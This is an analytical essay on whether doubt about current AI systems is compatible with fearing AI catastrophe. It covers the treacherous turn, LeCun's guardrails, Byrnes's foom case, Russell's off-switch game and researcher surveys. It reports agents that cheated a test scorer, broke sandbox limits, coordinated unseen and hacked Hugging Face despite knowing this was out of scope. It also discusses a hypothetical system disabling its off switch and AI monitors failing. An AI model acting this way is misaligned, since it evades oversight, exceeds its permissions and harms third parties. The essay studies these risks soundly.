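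Yudkowsky and Soares also question how much people can learn from experience. Engineers made aeroplanes safe by studying crashes, but people might not get a second attempt with a machine that could overpower everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch. Bostrom had argued that earlier tests might not help. While a misaligned system is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise correct it. That reason disappears once the system is strong enough to resist them. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

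Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can study in weaker systems. They may be right about the weaker systems. The disagreement is about whether good behaviour in a system that could not get away with misbehaving predicts good behaviour in one that could. Awkwardly for the doomers, years of good behaviour would hardly count against their position. But people face the same difficulty with a new treasurer, whose honesty with the petty cash is some evidence, though not conclusive, of how she will treat the main account.

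The second premise is only that companies will build such machines before they can align them, and the record of 2026 favours the doomers on this point. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees complained to executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. Marcus blames greed and wants OpenAI's management replaced, but competition gives every company a similar reason to hurry.

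### Do capable machines have to want anything?

Pinker has complained for years that doomers confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same point in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), arguing that people have a drive for dominance because they evolved in social groups where status mattered, and that nothing similar would shape a machine.

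When Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, he mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters in the online thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, which doesn't involve lust. The warehouse system disables its switch because it calculates that this will get more orders out. This decisively answers Pinker's joke, but not his other complaint, that the paperclip scenario assumes a system pursuing one goal fanatically. People have many goals that restrain each other, and a trained system might too.

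LLMs made the third premise look weaker for a time. A text predictor imitates people, so if developers ask it to imitate a helpful assistant, it may simply be helpful. Alexander, in *The Hugging Face Incident*, accepts that early LLMs were like this but says the reprieve was temporary. Companies want agents that finish long tasks, so they add reinforcement learning on work such as coding and hacking. He expects this to produce three kinds of goals: completing the current task, repeating the kinds of actions that earned rewards, and gaining abilities that make success more likely in general.

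He doesn't claim that such a system has feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the same loose way, as when people say that a chess program wants to keep its queen. The program defends the queen against every attack it finds, and its opponent should plan for that. A system has a goal in this sense if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result when someone blocks the old ones.

### LeCun's guardrails

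LeCun accepts that future machines will have goals. He rejects the fourth premise because he thinks engineers can fix the goals in advance. The design he published in 2022 includes a part that scores predicted outcomes and that training can't alter. He has since described systems that plan with a world model but also have to obey safety rules. Roughly, such a system chooses its plan by solving

minimise C(predicted result), subject to Gᵢ(predicted result) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i

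C measures how far a plan's result falls short of the task a person has set. Each G measures how badly the plan breaks one safety rule, and the system rejects any plan that breaks a rule, however well it would do the task. A kitchen robot might have a rule against moving its arm quickly while it holds a knife and somebody is nearby. The warehouse system could have a rule against touching its switch, and it would then leave the switch alone even if touching it would lower C.

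LeCun thinks LLMs can't offer this guarantee. Developers can train an LLM to refuse dangerous requests, but this only makes a bad answer less likely, and an unusual prompt may still produce one. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of his Davos interview that January, he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster". In this respect he is more alarmed by the industry's present course than many enthusiasts are, though he expects a disaster much smaller than extinction.

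His proposal is clearest for dangers that engineers can measure, such as speed or force. It is harder to write a formula for "do not deceive the shareholders" or "do not gain undue influence over an election". In practice engineers would have to train another network to recognise such things, and that network would make errors too. If it misses one harmful plan in a million and the system considers ten million harmful plans, about ten will pass the test. If breaking the rules helps with the task, those ten may score better than all the harmless plans, and the system will then choose a harmful one. The more thoroughly it searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that its guardrails wrongly allow.

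The guardrails also apply only to the result the system predicts, so it won't avoid an injury it fails to foresee. LeCun has compared such rules to the laws that align people and companies with the common good. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the difficulty, because companies hire clever people to find actions that are profitable, harmful and legal. Legislators then amend the law after the harm is done. This works as long as the company can't stop them, and whether it would work for an AI system depends on the fifth premise.

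Another objection to the fourth premise is that the strange goals training will produce don't have to be fatal. *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses how human-like an AI's motives need to be. The talk is based on an essay in which Carlsmith argues that a system with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A guide dog doesn't share its owner's plans for the day, but she can rely on it at a road crossing. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence faces situations unlike any in its training, and that small differences in motive matter most in those situations.

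### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the behaviour of OpenAI's agents gave both sides better evidence than thought experiments. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents ran in separate sandboxes and had no permission to contact each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved shared board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

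Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions over several days, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the hack, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls one of the main points of the company's own account.

After six days at OpenAI, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored the test worked. Early reports had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test, and that they then spent days trying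 to get the scorer to accept the cheats. He describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that work.

This is good evidence for the third premise in the loose sense of "goal". The agents kept working towards the same result for days, divided the work and tried new routes when old ones failed. It is also evidence for the fourth, because OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could solve the problems, but the agents worked on getting a high score. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, many of them understood the instructions well enough to state in their messages that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, and nearly all of these joined in anyway.

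The evidence for instrumental convergence is more mixed. The agents gathered access and helpers because these helped their score, as the theory predicts. They showed less interest in survival. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes individual agents that "sacrificed" their own runs to get information for the group. This is consistent with the theory, because a system is expected to protect itself only when that serves its goal, and these agents shared a goal. But there is no sign that the agents had any aim beyond the test, or a plan to keep power after it ended.

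Several circumstances made bad behaviour more likely. The test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for it, and the agents that began communicating had received, by mistake, a task they could not complete honestly.

LeCun thinks such circumstances explain the whole incident. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He called the recent incidents totally preventable and said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, found the attack "very weird and unprecedented," but he too blamed mistakes by engineers. Marcus also says so-called rogue agents do what their makers programmed them to do.

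Alexander agrees with much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that the AI in the paperclip story also does only what it was told, and "that's how misalignment was always going to work". Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, says the report matched the doomers' predictions on more levels than he had thought possible. He adds that if it had been published as fiction, readers would have found the people too blind and the AIs too perfect an illustration. Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That was an impression, and a full takeover would also require the AIs to want one.

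Bad sandboxes can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also found cheating in tests that had nothing to do with hacking, including one about a protein database and one about a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the motives of AI agents, told reporters that this suggested deeper causes. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from the main developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents had invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

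So LeCun is right that a better sandbox would have prevented this break-in, but the agents' habit of cheating seems to come from their training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is compatible with LeCun's position, since he already considers LLM agents unsafe by design. He and the doomers can agree that training produced the wrong goals here, but they disagree about whether a different design could avoid the problem. The incident can't settle that disagreement because no one has built a comparable agent using LeCun's design.

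The investigation was also limited. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the inquiry to one week, although the agents had been hacking through systems for two months. The team had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk said that the AI analysis tended to be "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The scale of the attack is well established, but claims about the agents' goals deserve more caution.

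### Could the machines win?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict with people without predicting how. They compare this to chess, where we know a leading program will beat an amateur even though we can't predict its moves. But chess players start with the same pieces, and even a very strong player will lose if she starts with only a king and a few pawns. People would start with control of the armies, power stations, factories and off switches, and it isn't obvious how much intelligence it would take to overcome that advantage.

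Doomers have therefore written scenarios to show how it might happen. In the darker ending of AI 2027, which Alexander co-wrote, people hand over the pieces voluntarily. A superintelligent AI appears to be aligned, brings cures and prosperity, fills the land with factories, and exterminates humanity in 2030, when people have got in its way. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with this passage and notes that 2027 was then about six weeks away. Alexander and his co-authors had called 2027 the single most likely year when they published the scenario, though Pinker acknowledges that their median estimates were later. A detailed story like this is less probable than the general claim it illustrates, so flaws in the story only slightly weaken the fifth premise. The story does show that the argument relies on people trusting the machine for years.

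Narayanan and Kapoor think people can avoid doing so. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that safety depends on limiting power. Companies already know many ways to limit the power of staff and software they don't fully trust. They can give an agent access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, keep records for auditors, and install circuit breakers that stop everything when something unusual happens. None of these methods requires solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of many people's jobs.

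They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform people at some of the skills a takeover would need. Election forecasting, for example, may be hard because the world is unpredictable, in which case a machine a thousand times cleverer than people would be only slightly more accurate. They make a similar argument about persuading people to act against their own interests. Both arguments depend on how much room there is to improve on human performance, and there may be much more room in a skill like finding flaws in software.

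Ordinary controls, as OpenAI used them, worked poorly in the July incident. The company was running tens of thousands of agents with too little monitoring, and Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that OpenAI had failed to apply the controls they recommend. The incident also supports their view in one respect, because Hugging Face used its own AI model to investigate and defend itself. An AI that attacks will usually face other AIs defending the target, and these may not share its goals.

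But the incident also showed how controls can fail when they depend on AI. The investigators used a participant in the attack to read the evidence, because reading it by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They saw no specific cases of lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. Suppose a company has one human supervisor for every 1,000 agents, and each agent does as much in a day as a person does in a week. The supervisor would have to review 1,000 weeks of human work every day, so she would have to delegate nearly all of the review to other agents. If those agents were trained the same way as the ones they monitor, they may have the same faults.

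A takeover would also require machines to keep what they gained. The agents in July used their access for about a week before people shut them out. Carlsmith's fourth step is that misaligned AI does enormous damage, and his fifth is that people never regain control. He thought it more likely than not that they would regain it, partly because a disaster that did around a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments into acting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough system to avoid giving such a warning.

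### If current systems did reach AGI

Only some of these objections depend on current systems falling short. If AGI were built, Pinker's claim that no system is good at everything would lose most of its force, because an AGI's abilities would by definition be general enough for the argument. He could still doubt that it would go far beyond people, and an AGI would still need slow experiments in biology and engineering. His denial that intelligence brings a lust for power would remain as true and as incomplete as it is now.

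Slow adoption would provide some protection. An AGI could do much of the work that makes adoption slow, such as rewriting old software and retraining staff, but it could not shorten a five-year drug trial to a month or make a parliament vote sooner. The delay would protect hospitals and courts better than AI companies, where an AGI would already be at work.

Ordinary controls would hold up best, because they don't depend on AI being weak. An employer can limit the access of an employee who is cleverer than she is. Controls would be harder to enforce against an AGI that was as good at breaking into computers as the best human experts and could run in a million copies, and they would still work only if companies accepted the drawbacks of using them.

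If the AGI were an LLM, LeCun's guardrails would not help, because he designed them for a different kind of machine and says that LLMs cannot have them. He would then have been wrong about what LLMs could do, but his claim that nobody can make them safe could still be right.

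## Why some who doubt current systems still fear AI

Some doubters fear AGI because another kind of system might reach it even if LLMs never do. Others fear LLMs themselves, because people are giving them responsibilities they can't handle.

### What doubt does to the numbers

The probabilities in this table are illustrative and don't belong to anyone in the debate.

| | Period | Chance of AGI | Chance of doom if AGI comes | Chance of doom |
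|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried believer in current systems | Ten years | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Worried doubter | Ten years | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Worried doubter | This century | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Calm believer in current systems | Ten years | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |

Over ten years, the doubter's estimate of the chance of doom seems far lower than the worried believer's, but most of that gap disappears over a longer period. If the worried believer gives AGI a 95 per cent chance this century, she puts the chance of doom at 19 per cent, compared with the doubter's 16. The calm believer could be certain of AGI and still put it at only 1 per cent. Doubting current systems therefore mainly leads people to expect the danger later, while how large they think it is depends largely on how likely they think doom is if AGI is built.

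Estimates people give in public don't always fit the table's fourth column. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes doom as a catch-all term that includes people using AI as a weapon, which doesn't require AGI.

The table assumes that AGI would be equally dangerous whichever method produced it. Suppose the doubter thinks LLMs would be safer than whatever replaces them. She might put the chance of doom at 20 per cent if AGI comes in the next ten years and 40 per cent if it comes later. Her total for the century is then

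10% × 20% + 70% × 40% = 30%

This is well above the worried believer's 19 per cent, so doubting LLMs can make a person more pessimistic.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden successor

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is pessimistic even though he doesn't expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He fears the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), in which a small group develops a new kind of AI and reaches superintelligence almost without warning, a leap that people in the field call "foom". He estimates that over 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect smooth progress from LLMs to superintelligence, and he is baffled that so many of them put p(doom) at 50 per cent or less.

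Byrnes says LLMs can't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If people were like LLMs, he says, they would need something like angels to keep assigning them tasks and putting their projects back on track. He doesn't expect more training or better tools to change this. He says he won't argue for that belief in the essay, but he suggests LLMs are limited because they get nearly all their abilities by imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful quickly, but it's unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know.

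*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a partly invented example. A network with random weights might have a 10^-50 chance of writing a particular difficult proof. Pre-training raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30 per cent. On these numbers, pre-training multiplies the chance by 10^47 and everything afterwards by only 300.

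The results of 2026 have damaged this part of his argument most. Byrnes had cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize. An LLM has since done much of the work of proving it, so existing human knowledge did not limit it in mathematics. But Alpöge chose the problem and supplied the opening idea, and writing a proof that software can check is very different from running a company. Byrnes could still be right about long, unsupervised projects.

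Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning method built from about 100 million similar units. The design can't be too complicated, because it has to fit in the genome and humans split from chimpanzees quite recently. Yet people invented farming and rockets without any change to that design. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not. Byrnes therefore expects researchers to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", probably within 5 to 25 years.

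The brain proves that some physical system can learn like this. It's weaker evidence that people will find the method soon, since even a simple method can be very hard to guess. Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would have found it already by pointing out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases.

He expects the method to need very little computing power, perhaps one gaming chip, and a thousand times less than developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Greenblatt's estimate of the computation a brain does in a human lifetime is 15 times higher. Either the brain computes less than Greenblatt thinks, or the machine would have to learn more efficiently than a brain.

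Byrnes also expects that getting from a system that looks irrelevant to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 30 person-years at most, whereas AI 2027 assumes millions. He reasons that a system that doesn't imitate people has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty comes before it is useful. Once it can learn like a person, developers can make it bigger, run it faster and copy it. He thinks this last stretch would take between zero and two years, even without recursive self-improvement, and that superintelligence might arrive while the developers were still testing.

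If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres. Campaigns against LLMs might even help the people he considers most dangerous, the researchers looking for a replacement. Those researchers, including the ones at LeCun's company, can truthfully say that they don't like LLMs either.

In a comment under Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt disagrees about the speed. He argues that a weaker version of any new method would come first and that people would combine it with LLMs. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research this way, on a big cluster of chips, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He estimates that even in Go, going from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best person's would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He adds that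 modern LLMs took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain the core of one.

Byrnes answers that slow progress would require a bottleneck that keeps an already impressive system below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt's argument for slower progress is stronger, because LLMs did run into bottlenecks and nobody knows enough about their successor to rule them out. But slower progress would give people only somewhat more warning, and it wouldn't make the system any easier to align.

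### Why he thinks the successor would be harder to align

Byrnes agrees with most researchers that an ordinary LLM that seems nice usually is nice. Kind behaviour in human text is seldom the start of a ruthless plan, so an LLM that imitates it will usually stay kind too.

He expects a brain-like system to learn from people without copying them. Someone who sees Ahmed queue and get an ice cream learns how to get one, but she will only join the queue if she wants one. A machine that watched people being kind would likewise learn what kindness is, how people respond to it and how to fake it, but none of this would make it want to be kind.

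The system's goals would come from its reward function, the code that scores how well it is doing. Engineers have many examples of such code going wrong, including a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Programmers can also penalise only the misbehaviour they detect, so Byrnes thinks a system penalised for lying would learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying.

Continual learning would add another difficulty, because the system would keep changing after its makers had tested it. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. To check one of its decisions, a weaker AI would have to learn most of what the first AI had learned in those months, so checking one decision in a thousand would take almost as much work as checking all of them.

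Byrnes doubts that developers could build AGI from LLMs instead. If they could, he expects them to use much more reinforcement learning and rely much less on imitation, which would remove the main reason that LLMs behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence for this, since developers had trained them heavily to succeed at tasks. He adds that AGIs made from LLMs could invent the more dangerous kind.

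Byrnes is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Evolution could shape people's desires only indirectly, whereas programmers would write a brain-like system's reward function themselves. Byrnes guesses that the genome gives people compassion and respect for norms through the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. Most people do care about others, which gives this hope some support, although the existence of clever psychopaths shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

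### Russell's machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell's fear, which he set out in *Human Compatible* (2019), published before GPT-3, is about the objectives people give machines. Engineers usually build a machine to achieve its objective as well as possible, but people are bad at stating everything they care about, as King Midas found when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A more capable machine can do more harm with an incomplete objective, whether or not its design is brain-like.

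Russell wants machines that pursue people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. He and three colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why such a machine could have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an assistant is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 10. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let her veto it:

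- Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- Doing nothing gives 0.
- Proposing the action gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always judges correctly.

The assistant does best by leaving the decision to its owner. If it were certain that the action was worth 10 points, acting and asking would both give 10, and it would have no reason to keep the off switch working. If it is uncertain but the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking gives 6 − 10e points, so the assistant does better by acting without asking once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. A superintelligence might well think that people are wrong that often.

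Nobody trains LLMs in this way, so Russell has reasons to dislike the present approach whether or not it succeeds. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, quotes his complaint that companies invested vast sums in scaling without any comparable effort to understand what was going on. Russell makes this complaint as a doubter, but it supports a doomer's case equally well, because a company that doesn't understand its systems can't be confident that they will keep improving, or that they will remain safe if they do.

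### Sutskever, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, helped lead its team on controlling superintelligent AI, and left in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years of scaling were giving way to a new period of research. He expected current methods to keep improving but thought they lacked something important, because models generalise far worse than people. He described a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second.

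Sutskever thought a system that learns as well as a person, and can then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away, which is close to Byrnes's range. Both men think the successor to current systems could be dangerous, but Sutskever is trying to build it, while Byrnes says that inventing the next kind of AI is part of the problem. They also disagree about how people would prepare. Sutskever had come to favour releasing powerful AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine a system they haven't seen. Byrnes expects the crucial system to reach superintelligence before anyone releases it.

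Yudkowsky and Soares predict catastrophe only if somebody builds superintelligence, which could happen even if LLMs never lead to it. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before LLMs existed. Byrnes associates him with the older scenario of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's program improves itself with very little computing power.

Their policy proposals also show that they worry about more than LLMs. In their book, they call on governments to ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, and they suggest that no one be allowed more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Even that limit would be too loose if Byrnes is right about the gaming chip.

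Their argument depends on engineers training the system instead of choosing its goals. That is true of LLMs, LeCun's networks and probably anything brain-like. The argument would not apply to a machine whose goals engineers could write down and check. Unless the failure of LLMs led to such a machine, it would only postpone the danger.

### Marcus's fear of unreliable systems

Gary Marcus's main fear doesn't depend on a successor to current systems. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that catastrophe from AI was likely but extinction was vanishingly unlikely, since people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the world. By July he had raised his p(doom) to "maybe 3%". In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he explains that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed his mind. The company couldn't stop Grok producing antisemitic abuse, and Musk said that even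 if AI turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus imagines a reckless person with enormous wealth, influence over governments and a worldwide fleet of robots run by a poorly controlled AI that is "not necessarily very smart".

Doubt about LLMs makes the fear of military AI stronger, because a system that invents facts is more dangerous in control of a weapon than one that doesn't. Better systems would make each decision less dangerous, but people might then hand over more decisions to them. If the error rate fell by a factor of ten and armies used the system a hundred times as often, there would be ten times as many errors.

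Marcus also takes AGI seriously as a later danger. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* blames doomers for exaggerating what LLMs can do, but it also says even 10 or 20 years is not much time to prepare. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes his response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but he found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories plausible.

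### Unreliable AI in the armed forces

The American armed forces are already using LLMs. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a Pentagon platform that began with Google's Gemini. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, suggested using it for tasks ranging from drafting letters to analysing drone footage. A false statement in a letter is usually harmless, but one about who is in a vehicle filmed by a drone can get people killed.

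In February 2026 Hegseth demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's models, and the company resisted their use for mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons without human supervision. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, Marcus (2026) sided with Anthropic because he thinks generative AI, the broad class of systems that includes LLMs, is nowhere near reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. He also relayed a journalist's report of a study in which several models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The result is a reason not to assume that models have learned people's horror of nuclear weapons from human text, though it doesn't predict how often they would choose those weapons in reality, since nobody dies in a simulation and its designers decide how desperate the crisis is.

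In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings calls for a ban until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Predictability matters as well as accuracy, because an army can plan for shells that fail to explode 2 per cent of the time much more easily than for a system that is usually right but sometimes confidently wrong for no apparent reason.

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each decision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that people would catch every mistake. Suppose a system proposes 500 targets a day and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the mistakes would still approve five wrong targets a day, or more than 1,800 a year. They might also become less careful over time. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that seeing people as data points on a screen could desensitise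 soldiers to killing.

Defenders of military AI can fairly reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes without it, so the comparison should be between the errors people make with such a system and the errors they make on their own. Khlaaf says that generative AI is often only 50 per cent accurate, but no single figure can describe tasks as different as translating a message and identifying a target. Accuracy has to be measured for each use, but according to the Brennan Center the Pentagon has sharply reduced its testing of major weapons systems and its work on assessing civilian harm. Marcus's concern therefore still applies even if current models are better than he thinks, because the people using them may not know how good they are.

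### Could harm from weaker systems amount to doom?

Marcus suggests that unreliable AI could accidentally accelerate a war and cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths, a catastrophe that would still fall short of doom. A weak system would most plausibly come close to doom through nuclear war. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, which would still leave billions alive.

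Suppose, for illustration, that unreliable AI in warning and command systems doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war would rise from 22 to 39 per cent. If 2 per cent of such wars led to extinction, AI would add about 17 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war but only about a third of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. Someone could reasonably consider nuclear war the most urgent danger from AI and still have a very low p(doom).

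Weak systems are also unlikely to cause a permanent loss of control, because an AI that can't reliably run a company would struggle to hold on to power while people tried to take it back. In Marcus's scenario, the robots' owner might keep power for them, but then most people would have lost control to another person. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that systems short of AGI can do damage nobody ordered, but the agents didn't keep their access for long.

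### Would more time make AGI safer?

The most hopeful reply to those who fear a successor is that a delay gives researchers more time to make it safe. The worried doubter's 16 per cent in the table rests on the assumption that researchers learn nothing useful during the delay. If their work halved the chance of doom given AGI, her total would fall to 8 per cent. A later date can therefore mean less danger, which is a point in favour of doubters who are calm about AI.

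Extra time before AGI helps only if people use it to prepare. Russell thinks that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, humanity would start preparing at once. Byrnes likewise says that planning would be urgent even if AGI were 25 years away, as it is for climate change. He adds that waiting could make things worse, because companies will keep building data centres for LLMs. If a more efficient method arrived later, there would be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI.

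A sceptic could object that nobody can plan for a method they can't describe. Byrnes answers that researchers can study brains now. Russell's off-switch result also applies to any machine that weighs people's preferences, whatever it is made of. The objection is stronger against confident predictions. Greenblatt thinks a brain-like design is unlikely even if something very different replaces LLMs. If he is right, Byrnes's reasons for expecting a ruthless system may not apply to the successor. Someone who knows almost nothing about that successor has little reason to be sure that it will be lethal or safe.

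The usefulness of the time also depends on whether today's safety research, which mostly concerns LLMs, would apply to other kinds of AI. Greenblatt writes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that three kinds of work should transfer easily: training on people's ratings, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control (limiting what an untrusted system can do).

Byrnes disagrees about the ratings. Developers use them to nudge an LLM towards the better parts of what it has already learned, and they keep it from drifting too far. When training pushes harder, the model finds nonsense that scores well, like the "dhdhdhdh" in Karpathy's example. A brain-like system would have to learn everything from its rewards, so a nudge wouldn't be enough. Byrnes expects a powerful learner trained that hard to find effective ways to cheat instead of harmless nonsense.

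Control seems the most likely to carry over to a successor, because withholding a password works the same way against any design. Interpretability might carry over in part if the successor is also a neural network, but researchers would have to keep repeating their work on a system that never stops learning. If Byrnes is right about the ratings, training on them would be the least useful method for the successor, even though it has done the most to make chatbots well behaved.

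## What surveys and structured debates show about the two beliefs

Byrnes, Russell and Marcus all doubt that current systems will lead to AGI and still fear AI, but three examples don't show how common that combination is. Surveys give a rough idea, since most of the researchers who responded doubted that current methods would reach AGI. Most also thought catastrophic risks deserved attention, though far fewer seem to have expected doom.

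### How many researchers doubt current systems

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran in its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). In that survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 people who took part, 67 per cent were mainly academics and only 19 per cent worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

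The 76 per cent may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. If only 31 per cent answered the AGI questions too, that would be about 147 people. The margin of error would then be about 7 points either way, and a clear majority would still be doubters. A bigger worry is that people with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

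Press reports often omit this detail. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* says that over 60 per cent of researchers see a large role for symbolic AI in human-like reasoning. AAAI's figure is 61.8 per cent and counts those who thought at least half of the necessary techniques would have to be symbolic. If that is a share of only the people who answered the reasoning questions, it equals about a third of all respondents.

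Respondents may also have had either pure scaling or the full recipe in mind. AAAI's panel worked on the report between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were new. The survey is good evidence that academics were sceptical then, but it can't show how many of them changed their minds after the mathematical results of 2026.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, was published in March 2026, but its answers date from June and July 2024. Of 4,260 researchers, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. The question did not define AGI or give a date. Someone who expects AGI to come from a method other than current ones could agree that it is inevitable and still give the doubter's answer in the AAAI survey, as Byrnes presumably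 would.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to beat all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These answers are more recent than AAAI's, but they concern when AGI will arrive, not whether it will come from current systems.

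### Doubt and concern in the same survey

In a small survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked the same people about both beliefs, as is needed to find out whether doubt and fear go together. Field emailed 1,090 researchers and graduate students and got 111 responses. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce it, while 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

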